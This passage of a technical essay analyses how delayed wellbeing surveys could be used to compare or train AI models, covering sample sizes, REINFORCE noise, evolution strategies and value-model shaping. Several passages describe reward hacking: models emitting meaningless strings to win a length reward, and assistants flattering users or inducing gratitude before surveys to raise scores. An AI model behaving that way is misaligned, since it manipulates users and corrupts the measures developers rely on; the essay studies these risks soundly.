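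Picking the higher scorer has a positive expected gain at any sample size. Compared with tossing a coin, the gain is d × (p − 0.5), where p is the chance of choosing correctly. In the same example, this is 0.05 × 0.37, or 0.018 standard deviations, out of a possible 0.025. If the versions are equal, the developer loses nothing by choosing either. Picking the highest scorer also helps with more than two versions. In the earlier example with four versions and 400 users each, the winner's expected true lead was about half of what perfect knowledge would have given.

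A gain of 0.018 is only about a tenth of a point on the Satisfaction With Life Scale, which no individual user would notice. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects can still add up across hundreds of millions of users. That is a reasonable argument for running the comparison, but it doesn't make the result more certain. A developer who chose between versions using 1,000 users for each could defend the choice, but shouldn't advertise the winner as proven better for people.

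The rule also assumes that the developer has no other reason to prefer either version. If testers have doubts about the new version, or it costs more to run, the developer shouldn't release it just because it has a tiny lead in the survey. The developer can reduce the measured lead to allow for luck and ask whether what remains is worth the cost or risk. A larger sample also doesn't correct a biased comparison, such as one in which unhappy users of one version are less likely to answer the survey.

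### Severe harms need a separate check

Averages can hide serious harm to a few people, as in the ChatGPT example, and recruiting more users can't realistically solve this. Suppose one in 10,000 users of version A suffers a crisis because of the assistant, compared with two in 10,000 users of version B, and each crisis lowers the person's wellbeing by three standard deviations. Average wellbeing then differs between the versions by only 0.0003 standard deviations. By the formula above, detecting that difference would take about 174 million users per version.

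Counting crises directly requires far fewer users, because it ignores the ordinary variation in everyone else's wellbeing. For rare events with rates p₁ and p₂, 80% power requires about 7.85(p₁ + p₂)/(p₁ − p₂)² users per version, or around 236,000 in this example. That is still far more than most surveys could reach, and the calculation assumes that the developer can recognize every crisis and that none has another cause. Even if none of 2,500 users in a trial had a crisis, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 830, at 95% confidence.

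For more common harms, researchers can count how many people get worse by a meaningful amount. Luettgau and colleagues did this using short screening questionnaires for depression and anxiety. In each group, roughly 6–8% of people crossed the threshold for possible illness or worsened by at least two points, with no detectable difference between groups. Some people will get worse over a few weeks whichever assistant they use, so the developer has to look for an increase above that background rate. Detecting a rise from 7% to 8% would take about 11,000 users per version.

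Kirk and colleagues also looked at individuals and found a difference between the warm and cold versions that the average wellbeing scores had not shown. About 23% of participants became sadder about the conversations ending while liking the AI less, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of dependence. They estimated one extra case for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one. Although this pattern is not an illness and the statistical evidence was modest (p = 0.025 in a one-sided test), it would be a reason to examine the warm versions more closely before release.

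Developers can also check conversations directly for dangerous responses. Luettgau and colleagues used a second model to screen every reply for harmful advice and replace it before the participant saw it. Without that filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful message. A developer could run the same check on far more conversations than it could follow up with a survey, and reject a version that fails, whatever its average wellbeing score.

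## Can delayed outcomes tell a better response from a worse one?

Delayed outcomes can tell a better response from a worse one, but very inefficiently. If each user receives 500 responses, an experiment that varies a behaviour from one response to the next needs about 500 times as many users as an experiment that keeps each user on one version. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), so a company of that size might be able to measure one behaviour this way. Using survey totals to learn how to answer every kind of message would take far more data. Researchers working on the general problem of linking delayed outcomes to individual actions have mostly tested their methods on tasks that a computer can score.

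In the running example, a user's total of 27 reflects the combined effect of 500 responses and the user's job, health and marriage. For this reason, Anderson and colleagues describe long-term wellbeing as a credit assignment problem. They warn that as the delay grows and feedback becomes sparse and noisy, training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful.

### How REINFORCE would use one survey total

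REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient method, a kind of RL that adjusts a model's weights directly towards higher expected reward. According to Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, it assigns credit more crudely than any other approach. Applied to the wellbeing survey, it would work like this:

1. The model writes each response by sampling, so it could have written something else. The training software stores each response and the conversation up to that point.
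2. After 90 days, the software subtracts a baseline from the user's survey total. If the average total is 24, a total of 27 becomes +3.
3. For each of the 500 responses, the software calculates a gradient, the direction in which to change the weights to make that response more likely.
4. It adds up the 500 gradients and multiplies the sum by +3.
5. It averages the results over all users and moves the weights slightly in that direction.

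For one user, the calculation is

g = (R − b) × Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where R is the survey total, b is the baseline, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the model gave to response aₜ in context sₜ. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, and the sum runs over all the responses.

Every response gets the same +3, including the one about lentil soup. If a user scores 20, every response they received gets −4, and training makes all of those responses less likely, even if one of them gave excellent advice.

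REINFORCE is nevertheless unbiased. Its updates, averaged over enough users, point in the direction that raises the expected survey total, but this takes many users.

A popular newer method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. It still gives every part of an attempt the same credit. It also doesn't fit this problem well, because each user goes through the 90 days only once, so the model can't repeat the attempt under the same conditions. A developer could group similar users instead, but their lives would still differ.

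### Why more responses mean more noise

The noise is easiest to see with a single behaviour. Suppose the model asks a question before answering in a random half of its responses, and one adjustable number, the log-odds of asking, controls how often it does so. The gradient is then +½ for a response with a question and −½ for one without.

One user gets 260 responses with a question and 240 without, and the gradients of these responses add up to +10. The user scores 3 points above average, so they contribute +30, which pushes the model towards asking more questions. Another user gets 265 responses with a question and 235 without, and the gradients add up to +15. But this user loses their job and scores 4 points below average, so they contribute −60, which pushes the model towards asking fewer questions.

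Suppose that always asking rather than never asking raises life satisfaction by 0.05 standard deviations. In those units, the average contribution per user is 0.05/4, or 0.0125, however many responses there are. The noise in one user's contribution is about √500/2, or 11.2, roughly 900 times as large. Averaging over N users divides the noise by √N, so the developer needs 800,000 users just to make the typical error as small as the average contribution.

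The variance of that noise is proportional to the number of responses. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that, for a final reward between 0 and 1, the variance of the REINFORCE estimate is at most C × H, where H is the number of actions and C limits the size of a single action's gradient. The data needed for each update can therefore grow in proportion to H. A survey total rescaled from 0 to 1 meets the paper's condition on the reward.

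This is an upper limit, and Zhang cautions that the actual noise also depends on the baseline and on how the actions are related, so no single multiplier applies to every task. But RL for language models usually treats each token (a word or part of a word) as an action, so counting only 500 responses is a generous simplification.

The developer can reduce the data needed somewhat with a better baseline, by subtracting the total that each user's first survey would predict instead of the overall average. This reduces the data needed to compare versions by the same proportion, so the factor of 500 doesn't change.

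### The cost of randomizing each response

The factor of 500 comes from the following calculation. Suppose N users each receive T responses, and the developer randomly switches a behaviour on or off in each response with equal probability. Each use adds d/T to the user's outcome, so d is the effect of always using the behaviour instead of never using it. Everything else in the user's life makes the outcome vary with a standard deviation of 1.

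Let K be the number of responses in which a user gets the behaviour. Across users, K has a standard deviation of √T/2. The developer can estimate the effect of one use by fitting a straight line to the survey totals against K. The standard error of the line's slope is 1 divided by √N times the standard deviation of K, which is 2/√(TN). Always using the behaviour means T uses, so the standard error of the estimate of d is

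T × 2/√(TN) = 2√(T/N).

If the developer randomizes whole users instead, K is either 0 or T and has a standard deviation of T/2. The same steps give a standard error of 2/√N. The required number of users grows with the square of the standard error, so randomizing each response takes T times as many users as randomizing whole users.

If the behaviour is randomly switched on or off 500 times for each user, about 95% of users get it between 228 and 272 times, so the experiment mostly compares people whose experience was nearly the same. Randomly assigning each user to get the behaviour either every time or never compares 500 exposures with none.

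The formula for comparing versions gives a total of about 12,500 users to detect an effect of 0.05 with 80% power. Randomizing each response raises this to about 6.3 million. A developer who keeps the behaviour constant for longer needs fewer users, because the required number depends on how many times the behaviour is independently switched.

| What the developer switches at random | Switches per user | Users needed for d = 0.05 |
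|---|---|---|
| The whole user | 1 | 12,500 |
| Each week | 13 | 160,000 |
| Each conversation of ten responses | 50 | 630,000 |
| Each response | 500 | 6.3 million |

The standard error is larger because the developer observes only one total per user. If the developer could observe the effect of each response separately, with noise that added up to the same amount over 90 days, the standard error would be 2/√N again, even with a separate switch for each response.

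Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study learning from stored data that contain one outcome for a whole sequence of steps instead of a reward for each step. They prove that this increases the amount of data needed to learn a good policy by a factor of the number of steps. In the worst case no algorithm can avoid this increase, even when there are only two possible actions and the environment contains no randomness.

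*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) is more encouraging, concluding that learning from final outcomes alone is not inherently statistically harder than learning from step-by-step feedback, as long as the data cover the relevant behaviour well. But Emadi (2026), summarizing that work in *The Critical Horizon*, describes the two kinds of feedback as equivalent up to a polynomial factor. Learning from outcomes could therefore take 500 times as much data without contradicting the theorem, which would matter a great deal to someone recruiting users.

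### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the model uses the behaviour half the time, that every use has the same effect, that the effects add up, and that everyone answers the survey.

If a released model asks a question first in only 1% of its responses, instead of half, users differ even less in how many questions they get, and the developer needs 25 times as many users, or about 160 million. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) describes the same difficulty in training language agents, where rare actions can produce disproportionately large gradients that amplify the noise. A developer can avoid needing so many extra users by making the model ask more often during the experiment, if that seems safe.

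An experiment can still estimate the average effect of always using a behaviour when that effect varies between conversations, but the average may be useless. Asking a question first may help someone who has quarrelled with their sister and annoy someone who wants a spreadsheet formula. If the two effects cancel out, the average is zero. To detect them, the developer would have to estimate the effect separately for each kind of conversation.

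This matters most when a behaviour affects only rare conversations. Suppose a behaviour helps only people whose relationship is breaking down, who make up 2% of users. It is relevant to five of the responses each of them receives, and using it in all five improves their outcome by 0.5 standard deviations. Averaged over all users, the effect is 0.01 standard deviations. If a developer randomizes the behaviour in all 500 of each user's responses and looks only at how many used it, detecting the effect takes about 157 million people.

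If the developer can recognize the relevant conversations, it can randomize just those five responses and compare only the people who received them. It then needs about 630 such people, whom it could find among roughly 31,000 users. Recognizing the conversations reduces the number needed by a factor of 5,000. These figures assume an effect of half a standard deviation, which is huge for five responses. If the effect on those people were 0.05 standard deviations, the developer would need about 3.1 million users.

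Interactions between responses are harder to deal with. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (Qian, 2025) gives the example of a health app whose prompts work less well in quick succession because people tire of them. The measured effect of one prompt then depends on how often the app sends the others. An experiment in which nearly every user gets a behaviour 228 to 272 times also gives little idea of what happens at zero or 500. Some benefits may appear only if the assistant is consistent, for example if users learn that it will always tell them when a plan is bad. Randomly assigning each user to one version of the assistant measures such effects directly, because the user experiences that version consistently.

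In an extreme case, one bad response ruins the outcome. Ren and Xie show that when an outcome is good only if every step succeeds, the data needed can double with each extra step. If each response has an even chance of being good, about one user in 1,000 gets ten good responses in a row, and effectively nobody gets 500.

Effects may also fade as later conversations overwrite earlier ones. Emadi proves that when each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier step, the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of steps in between. The resulting limit, which Emadi calls the critical horizon, is in simplified form

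log(nΔ²) / log(1/η)

steps before the outcome. Here n is the number of observations, Δ² is the strength of the original signal, and η is the share of it that survives each step. In Emadi's example of a semiconductor factory, with η = 0.85, Δ² = 0.2 and 10,000 test wafers, the limit is about 47 steps.

No such measurements exist for conversations with an assistant. If the factory's values applied, surveying all 1.2 billion of OpenAI's weekly users would extend the limit only to about 119 responses, and the survey could not detect the effects of the first 380 or so. That is probably too pessimistic for important advice. If an assistant persuades someone in the first week to leave a job, that person will still feel the effects after hundreds of questions about spreadsheets.

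Incomplete follow-up also increases the number of people the developer has to enrol. If 28% of users answer the final survey, as in Anthropic's study, the developer has to enrol about 22 million people to get 6.3 million answers. As when comparing versions, enrolling more people won't correct the bias if the behaviour itself affects who answers.

### Could a billion users make up for it?

OpenAI could have enough users to detect an effect of 0.05 from one common behaviour. The 6.3 million users needed are only about 0.5% of its weekly total, so choosing among a few versions may not be the only statistically feasible use of delayed outcomes.

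The developer may need fewer users than that, since about 570,000 are enough for an 80% chance of getting the direction of the effect right. RL also doesn't require each update to be statistically significant, because errors in many small updates partly cancel out. The developer could also switch many behaviours on or off independently in the same responses. Testing 1,000 behaviours at once, with a strict correction for the number of tests, takes about three times as many users as testing one, or 19 million.

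Far fewer than 1.2 billion people would be available, though. If 10% of users agreed to take part and 28% of those answered the final survey, the developer would have about 34 million complete records. It could then reliably detect an effect of about 0.02. If only 1% agreed, the smallest detectable effect would be about 0.07. (Both consent rates are guesses.)

Many of these people would also receive fewer than 500 responses. If each use of a behaviour has a fixed effect, the amount of information depends on the total number of randomized responses linked to a survey result. Ten people with 50 responses each therefore provide as much information as one person with 500. In this example, the developer needs about 3.1 billion such responses in total.

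A more serious problem is that an effect of 0.05 is probably too large to expect from a single behaviour. Trials comparing whole versions of an assistant have found differences in general wellbeing of at most about 0.05, and any one of the many behaviours that differ between two versions presumably has a smaller effect. Detecting an effect of 0.01 requires 157 million users, and detecting one of 0.005 requires about 630 million. An effect of 0.002 requires 3.9 billion, more than three times the number of people who use OpenAI's products in a week.

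Learning a full response policy is harder still, because the best behaviour depends on the situation. Suppose the developer sorts conversations into 100 equally common kinds and wants to measure the effect of asking questions in each. Even if the overall effect is 0.05 and every kind contributes equally, this takes about 630 million users for a single behaviour. A language model could probably reduce that number by generalizing between similar kinds, but the survey data would be of little help in checking whether it had done so correctly.

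The delay is a separate obstacle because training takes many updates. Wei and colleagues used 200 updates to train a model for long computer tasks and 800 for mathematics. If each update required a new 90-day survey, 200 updates would take about 49 years. A developer could make many updates from one set of survey results, but the model would gradually move away from the behaviour that produced them. In Ren and Xie's analysis, the error can grow as the new policy relies more on actions that were rare in the original data.

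Even where randomizing each response is feasible, it is rarely the best use of the data. With 34 million complete records, a developer could detect an effect of about 0.001 by randomizing users instead of responses. The developer could also give some users a version with a rule such as asking a question before relationship advice but not before spreadsheet help. This would test a behaviour that depends on the situation without randomizing each response.

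### What long-horizon RL research has tested

Credit assignment has become an active field as language models take on longer tasks. Zhang's survey covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026. The benchmarks it lists cover mathematics, programming, web navigation, tool use and simulated environments, and researchers have evaluated the methods on sequences of 5 to 30 turns. Zhang calls credit assignment "largely unsolved" for personal assistants, where the reward depends on whether a user was satisfied.

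Several of the methods depend on things a wellbeing study can't provide. For example, VinePPO goes back to a point partway through a solution, has the model finish it several times, and compares the results, but a developer can't return a user to day 40 and try a different reply.

Other methods use a language model to read the finished record and estimate what would have happened if one turn had been different. Zhang warns that knowing the outcome is not enough to separate luck from causal contribution. If someone's life satisfaction rises after a promotion, the model might credit a reply about work even though the reply made no difference.

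Another method, CARL, concentrates training on points where the model was uncertain which action to take. In its own tests, it matched ordinary training with 72% fewer updates. But uncertainty doesn't measure how much a response affects someone's life, since a model can be uncertain about how to phrase a joke and confident about life-changing advice.

The evidence for these methods is also somewhat thin. Of 42 papers that Zhang examined in detail, only ten reported repeated training runs.

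In more than 1,200 runs, Wei and colleagues tested how the number of steps affects training. They compared GRPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the final reward from partway through an attempt. In a simulated pendulum task with five actions, GRPO beat the PPO variant that relied most on its critic with only four attempts per update. GRPO needed 256 attempts per update to beat it with 25 actions, and 65,536 with 200 actions.

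A critic can therefore greatly reduce the data needed for long tasks. For wellbeing, the critic would predict survey totals, and it would have to learn from the same scarce surveys.

*Agentic ESOpt* (2026) tested an approach that resembles randomizing whole users. It makes a small random change to all of a model's weights, keeps the change for an entire attempt, and then moves the weights towards the changes that scored well. Under some simplifying assumptions, this avoids the noise that builds up when a method randomizes every action. The experiment used Sudoku puzzles that took at least 5, 10 or 15 turns to solve. At 5 turns, PPO solved 91%, the whole-model method 90% and GRPO 85%. At 15 turns, the whole-model method solved 53%, GRPO 41% and PPO none, because PPO's critic learned nothing reliable from a single final reward.

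This result agrees with the calculation for users, although it comes from one puzzle and mostly one small model. Sudoku attempts are also easy to repeat, while each user supplies one survey total in 90 days. Emadi's experiments used artificial chains of steps and school mathematics problems. None of these three papers measured a delayed human outcome.

The closest test with real people used a fitness app, not a language model. HeartSteps enrolled 37 sedentary adults for six weeks. Five times a day, if the person was available, the app randomly sent either a suggestion to take a short walk or stretch (60% of the time) or nothing. Researchers usually run trials like this to measure immediate responses, such as steps in the next half hour, and *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) gives a formula for how many participants they need. Qian reanalysed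 the HeartSteps data to see whether suggestions in the first five weeks affected how much people walked in the sixth.

Qian estimated that one suggestion raised average daily steps in the sixth week by 69 (95% interval −107 to 245). The estimated effect was 344 steps for the first suggestion and fell by 3.4 steps with each later decision. This would mean that the earliest suggestions mattered most, the opposite of what we would expect if effects faded, but the intervals for both of these estimates included zero.

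Those five weeks included 175 decisions. If the effects add up, the interval for the effect of always sending a suggestion rather than never sending one is about −19,000 to 43,000 steps a day. This width is roughly what we should expect, because the formula 2√(T/N) gives a standard error of more than four standard deviations for 175 decisions (T) and 37 people (N).

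## What methods lie between choosing a version and training each response?

A developer can use a 90-day survey to learn more than which of four versions did best, without working out how much each of a user's 500 responses contributed to the result. One approach keeps each user's assistant the same for the 90 days but makes the assistants differ in more ways between users, from a few settings to every weight in the model. Another replaces the survey with a prediction or simulation that is available immediately. This removes the delay, but it also lets the developer optimize an imperfect measure with RL for as long as they like.

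### Varying several settings at once

A developer could use lines in the system prompt to switch ten settings on or off, such as shorter replies or a question before any advice. Each user would get a random combination and keep it for 90 days. Every user would count towards every comparison, so one experiment would estimate all ten effects about as precisely as it would estimate one. The trial of personal advice from GPT-4o used this design with three settings.

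The estimates together give a direction in which to change the assistant. To find out how accurate that direction is, suppose N users each get a random combination of p settings, with effects g₁ to g_p in standard deviations of the outcome. Write ‖g‖ for the square root of the sum of the squared effects. Each estimate has a standard error of 2/√N, so the p errors have a combined squared length of about 4p/N. Nearly all of that error is at right angles to the true direction. By Pythagoras, the estimated direction has length √(‖g‖² + 4p/N), and its agreement with the true one (the cosine of the angle between them) is about

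‖g‖ / √(‖g‖² + 4p/N).

An agreement of 1 means the direction is exactly right, and 0 means it is unrelated to the true direction. For small changes of a fixed total size, the agreement also equals the share of the best possible gain that the developer gets. The table assumes ‖g‖ = 0.05.

| Settings | Agreement with 10,000 users | Agreement with 1 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
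| 100 | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| 625 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| 1 billion | 0.00008 | 0.0008 |

With a million users and 625 equal effects, each effect is 0.002, the same size as its standard error. The developer would correctly identify the sign of the effect for about 84% of the settings.

Keeping ‖g‖ at 0.05 for any number of settings is optimistic, though. If 625 settings each had an effect of 0.002, switching all of them from the worse option to the better one would raise wellbeing by 1.25 standard deviations, about four times the effect of six months with the Mexican mental health app. A more realistic assumption is that the effects add up to 0.05 regardless of the number of settings. With a million users, agreement then falls to 0.71 at 25 settings instead of 625.

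Choosing among all combinations of 25 settings still applies much more optimization pressure than choosing among four versions, because the survey can contribute up to 25 bits (17 nats) to the choice instead of two. Luck inflates the winner's estimated gain, as it does in any such selection, but extremal effects are probably the greater danger. A typical user has the better option for 10 to 15 of the 25 settings, while the winning combination is meant to have it for all 25. Shorter replies and fewer questions, for example, might each help people but together make the assistant curt. With a million users, nearly 1,000 people would have tried each combination of ten settings, but 25 settings have 33 million combinations, so probably nobody would have tried the winner. The developer should therefore test it on new users against the current version before releasing it.

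### Searching over settings with Bayesian optimization

Some settings are quantities, such as how warm the assistant is or how much weight training gives to thumbs-up ratings. Bayesian optimization searches for good values in a few rounds. The developer tests some combinations and fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings produce similar outcomes. The model predicts the outcome of each untested combination and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The next round tests combinations whose predicted outcomes are good or highly uncertain.

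In *Experimenting, Fast and Slow*, Feng, Daulton and colleagues (2025) describe how Meta uses this method to tune its products. Long tests usually leave time for only two to four rounds, each with perhaps 8 to 64 combinations. Four rounds of a 90-day survey would take almost a year. To save time, Meta runs one long experiment on a fixed spread of combinations alongside a series of short experiments on new ones. A joint model estimates how the short-term results relate to the long-term ones, and Meta uses it to choose which combinations to try next. The search takes only as long as one long experiment, and Feng and colleagues report that it saves over 60% of experimental resources.

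Meta's long experiments last about two weeks, so their results are not yet evidence about outcomes after three months. The short experiments also help only if data from users' first few days can help predict the later result. In one of Meta's tests, the best of three combinations on the first day was no longer the best a week later. Feng and colleagues found that adding poor short-term measures could make predictions worse than using none, and built a model that learns to give such measures little weight. In simulations with four to ten settings, their parallel design led to better long-term results than testing in sequence.

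They also warn engineers against using metrics too far removed from the change being tested. Someone improving how a phone app stores data might try to increase daily active users, even though the effects on storage and data use are much easier to measure. Life satisfaction is similarly far removed from a change to one line of a system prompt. A closer measure, such as regret about a decision, would need fewer users, but it is weaker evidence of how people's lives are going.

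The optimization pressure is still modest. Picking the best of 64 independent combinations applies about 3.2 nats, and later rounds add somewhat more because they concentrate on promising combinations. The main risk is again extremal, this time from an outcome the developer forgot to measure. Feng and colleagues give the example of an engineer who maximizes the quality of uploaded videos and ends up with uploads that fail on slow connections. A developer that searches for higher life satisfaction should therefore also set minimum levels for outcomes such as contact with friends.

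This method could also connect surveys to training without scoring any response. One of the benchmarks in *Experimenting, Fast and Slow* tunes the seven or ten weights that Instagram's feed uses to combine predictions into one ranking score. An AI developer has similar weights that determine how much each reward signal counts in RL. It could train several models with different reward weights, give each model to a random group of users, and use their survey totals to choose the next reward weights to try. The surveys would then affect training only through these few weights. Each combination would need its own training run, which makes this much more expensive than changing a system prompt.

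### Scoring whole models with evolution strategies

Evolution strategies treat every weight in the model as a setting. Each update has four steps:

1. Make m copies of the model and add a different small random change to all the weights of each copy.
2. Score each copy on the task.
3. Subtract the average score and divide by the standard deviation, so that copies with above-average scores get positive numbers.
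4. Multiply each random change by its copy's number, average the results, and move the original model a little in that direction.

The change to the weights is (α/m) × Σ Zᵢεᵢ, where εᵢ is the random change to copy i, Zᵢ is its standardized score, and α sets the size of the step. For a wellbeing survey, each user would talk to one copy for 90 days, and each copy's score would be the average survey total of its users. The developer would not have to work out which responses affected the survey results.

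Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, trained models with up to 8 billion weights using only 30 copies per update, although the table of agreements makes this look hopeless for models with billions of weights. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by arithmetic, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points across seven models. PPO raised it by 18 points and GRPO by 21, with the same number of scored answers.

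*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can improve even when its updates barely agree with the useful direction. By the paper's calculation, each update to a model with 7 billion weights, using 30 altered copies, moves the model about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one. The agreement is therefore less than 0.0001, but the model improves because most of the irrelevant movement barely affects its answers. In the paper's Sudoku experiment, all 30 copies scored worse than the original for long stretches, yet the original still improved. The copies' relative scores showed which changes were less harmful, and averaging the changes reduced the irrelevant movement. Low agreement is therefore a problem only if irrelevant movement does harm or the developer needs to keep the model close to where it started.

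Their formula also gives an estimate of how much survey noise matters. If the copies' true effects have a standard deviation of s and each copy has n users, noise reduces the useful part of an update to s/√(s² + 1/n) of what it would be with perfect scores. With s at 0.03 and 2,500 users per copy, that fraction is 83%. Each update would need 75,000 users, which a large company could manage. But random changes to the weights may affect wellbeing much less than deliberate design choices do. If s were 0.003, reaching 83% would take 7.5 million users per update.

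Time is a worse problem, because the 500 updates that Dailey and colleagues made in their main experiments would take 123 years if each required a 90-day survey. In their approximation, one update with 500 times as many copies and a step 500 times as large would make the same progress. This would need 15,000 copies and 37.5 million completed surveys, slightly more than the 34 million that a company with OpenAI's user base might collect. The approximation probably fails for such a large step, because the direction of improvement changes along it. Running that many copies may be the easier part, since *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) describes a method that can give every generated response its own perturbation. The developer would also be asking millions of people to spend three months with a model that may be slightly worse than the one they had.

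Limited but encouraging evidence suggests that evolution strategies are less prone to Goodhart's law. Qiu and colleagues trained a model to give short answers and checked whether it cheated. GRPO with little or no KL penalty sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Evolution strategies did not, and they changed the model less for a similar reward. With one choice of settings, they reached a slightly higher reward than the best GRPO model, with a KL divergence of 0.81 rather than 1.59. Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies favour solutions that still work after small random changes to the model, which an isolated trick may not. But a general tendency to make people feel grateful just before a survey could easily survive such changes. Random assignment protects this method from most causal errors, but adversarial effects would be a serious risk over many updates.

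### Does fine-tuning have only a few effective dimensions?

Another reply to the problem of billions of weights is that only a few directions matter after pretraining. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) found that adjusting a small number of parameters could work as well as fine-tuning the whole model.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to explain why its method, MeZO, works. MeZO shifts all the weights in one random direction, then in the opposite direction, and updates them based on the difference in loss (the error that training is meant to reduce). On a model with 13 billion weights, it came within 1% of ordinary fine-tuning or beat it on 7 of 11 tasks. The paper's theory suggests that MeZO's speed depends on the number of directions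 in which the loss curves appreciably, not on the number of weights. But MeZO took 20,000 steps where ordinary fine-tuning took 625, which is a serious drawback when each step needs a new survey.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used reinforcement learning to train just 13 numbers in a model with 8 billion weights. The model reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, cite evidence that a few directions account for most of the improvement in fine-tuning.

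If 13 known directions were enough for wellbeing, and ‖g‖ were still 0.05, a survey of 10,000 users would give an agreement of 0.57 and a survey of a million would give 0.99. However, these experiments used tasks with answers a computer could check, and no comparable result exists for wellbeing. GSM8K also tests a skill the model may already have, so a small adjustment could be enough to bring it out. Improving advice about marriages, jobs and bereavement might take a larger adjustment.

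Researchers also disagree about whether random search is a good way to find the few directions that matter. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that evolution strategies applied to all the weights are ineffective and unstable in large models, because nearly every random change is at right angles to the best direction and the irrelevant movement accumulates. It proposes searching a small space built from directions that ordinary training has already found useful. The results of Qiu and colleagues show that the full search can work, at least when scores are clean, but noisy or sparse scores make it harder. According to *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), training stalls when there are too few copies, because almost none of the comparisons contain a usable signal. Standardizing the scores makes this worse. With two copies, the better one always gets +1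 and the worse one −1, so a lucky difference of 0.001 in the survey average has the same influence as a real difference of 0.1.

For wellbeing, the approach in *Hyper-ES* seems more practical. A developer could use easily collected signals to find directions in weight space that make the model warmer, franker or briefer, then use surveys only to decide how far to move along each. That would reduce a search over billions of weights to an experiment with a few settings.

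### Training on predicted outcomes

All the methods so far require waiting for real surveys. Companies often avoid the wait by predicting the long-term result from early measurements. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* notes that companies commonly base launch decisions on short experiments, and offers a statistical framework for estimating the longer-term effects. Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2023), in *Targeting for Long-Term Outcomes*, fill in missing long-term outcomes with predictions and use these to choose whom to target. They applied this to discounts for subscribers to *The Boston Globe*, with long-term revenue as the outcome.

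A prediction based on early measurements is reliable if they capture every way the treatment affects the later outcome. This condition is hard to meet for an assistant. Flattery might improve people's mood in the first week but damage their friendships over the next eleven weeks, and a prediction based on mood would then favour the wrong version. A developer that uses the prediction only to choose among four versions can at worst release the wrong one.

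Companies have optimized recommender systems for predicted long-term outcomes on a large scale, but the outcome has usually been continued use. Feng and colleagues list usage, content production and interactions with others among the long-term outcomes that matter to Meta, and their Instagram benchmark maximizes engagement. A platform records these automatically for every user, but it has to ask people about their wellbeing, and many won't answer. Denton and colleagues mention platforms that have tried to build wellbeing measures from direct user feedback, but consider optimizing recommenders for long-term wellbeing an unsolved problem.

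Anderson and colleagues propose using predictions to train assistants as well. The easiest signals to measure, among those they describe, are behaviours that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty or consider another person's perspective. A grader can score these in a single reply, but researchers would first have to check that they lead to better outcomes. They could do this by making each behaviour a lasting setting and testing it with a delayed survey.

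A more resource-intensive signal comes from a value model, which reads part of a conversation and predicts the outcome. Suppose it predicts a survey total of 24.0 before the assistant's first reply, 24.3 after it, and 23.9 after the second. The replies could get rewards equal to the changes in prediction, +0.3 and −0.4, long before the survey. If the user eventually scores 27, the training software adds a final reward of +3.1, the real total minus the last prediction. The three rewards add up to +3.0, the real total minus the first prediction, so any errors in the later predictions cancel out.

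Potential-based shaping gives training a more frequent signal without changing which behaviour earns the most reward overall. Anderson and colleagues point out that it helps with credit assignment but not with deciding what to reward. The technique works as described only if the real survey result eventually arrives for each conversation.

A developer that doesn't want to wait will be tempted to leave out the survey. Without it, the rewards in the example add up to −0.1, and nothing corrects the value model's mistakes. RL will reinforce any reply that raises the last prediction, whether or not the reply helps the user.

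Training on a predictor allows the heavy optimization pressure that slow surveys would prevent. With real surveys, the developer runs out of answers after a few updates. A value model trained on a thousand surveys could score ten million responses, and RL could run for thousands of steps against the same errors in that model. The extra steps add no information about wellbeing, so the number of surveys still limits the gain, as in the law that Aouad and colleagues proposed.

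Causal errors are probably the first danger, because a predictor trained on ordinary conversations will learn signs that someone's life is already going well, such as mentions of weekend plans. Conversations from an experiment with randomly assigned settings would make better training data, at least for the behaviours that the settings change. Extremal errors become more likely as RL produces replies unlike any in the data. A reasonable compromise would be to train a few candidates lightly with the predictor, then choose among them with a real survey.

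### Comparing whole conversations

The most expensive signal Anderson and colleagues describe is a comparison of whole conversations. The developer follows up with users, for example by asking whether they regret a decision, and treats the conversation with the better outcome as the preferred one. Training then makes the replies in that conversation more likely. No one has to decide which reply led to the better outcome, but helpful and unhelpful replies in the same conversation get the same label.

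These labels are useful only if the outcome is closely connected to the conversation. Suppose one of two conversations truly reduces later regret by 0.5 standard deviations more than the other. Because the users differ in many other ways, the person who had the better conversation reports less regret only 64% of the time. The label is wrong the other 36% of the time, which is close to the error rate that Aouad and colleagues tested in their experiments with noisy labels. If the true difference is 0.1, the label is wrong 47% of the time, and the developer needs about 220 such comparisons to have an 80% chance that most of the labels favour the better kind of conversation. For life satisfaction, where one conversation might make a difference of 0.01, the developer would need about 22,000.

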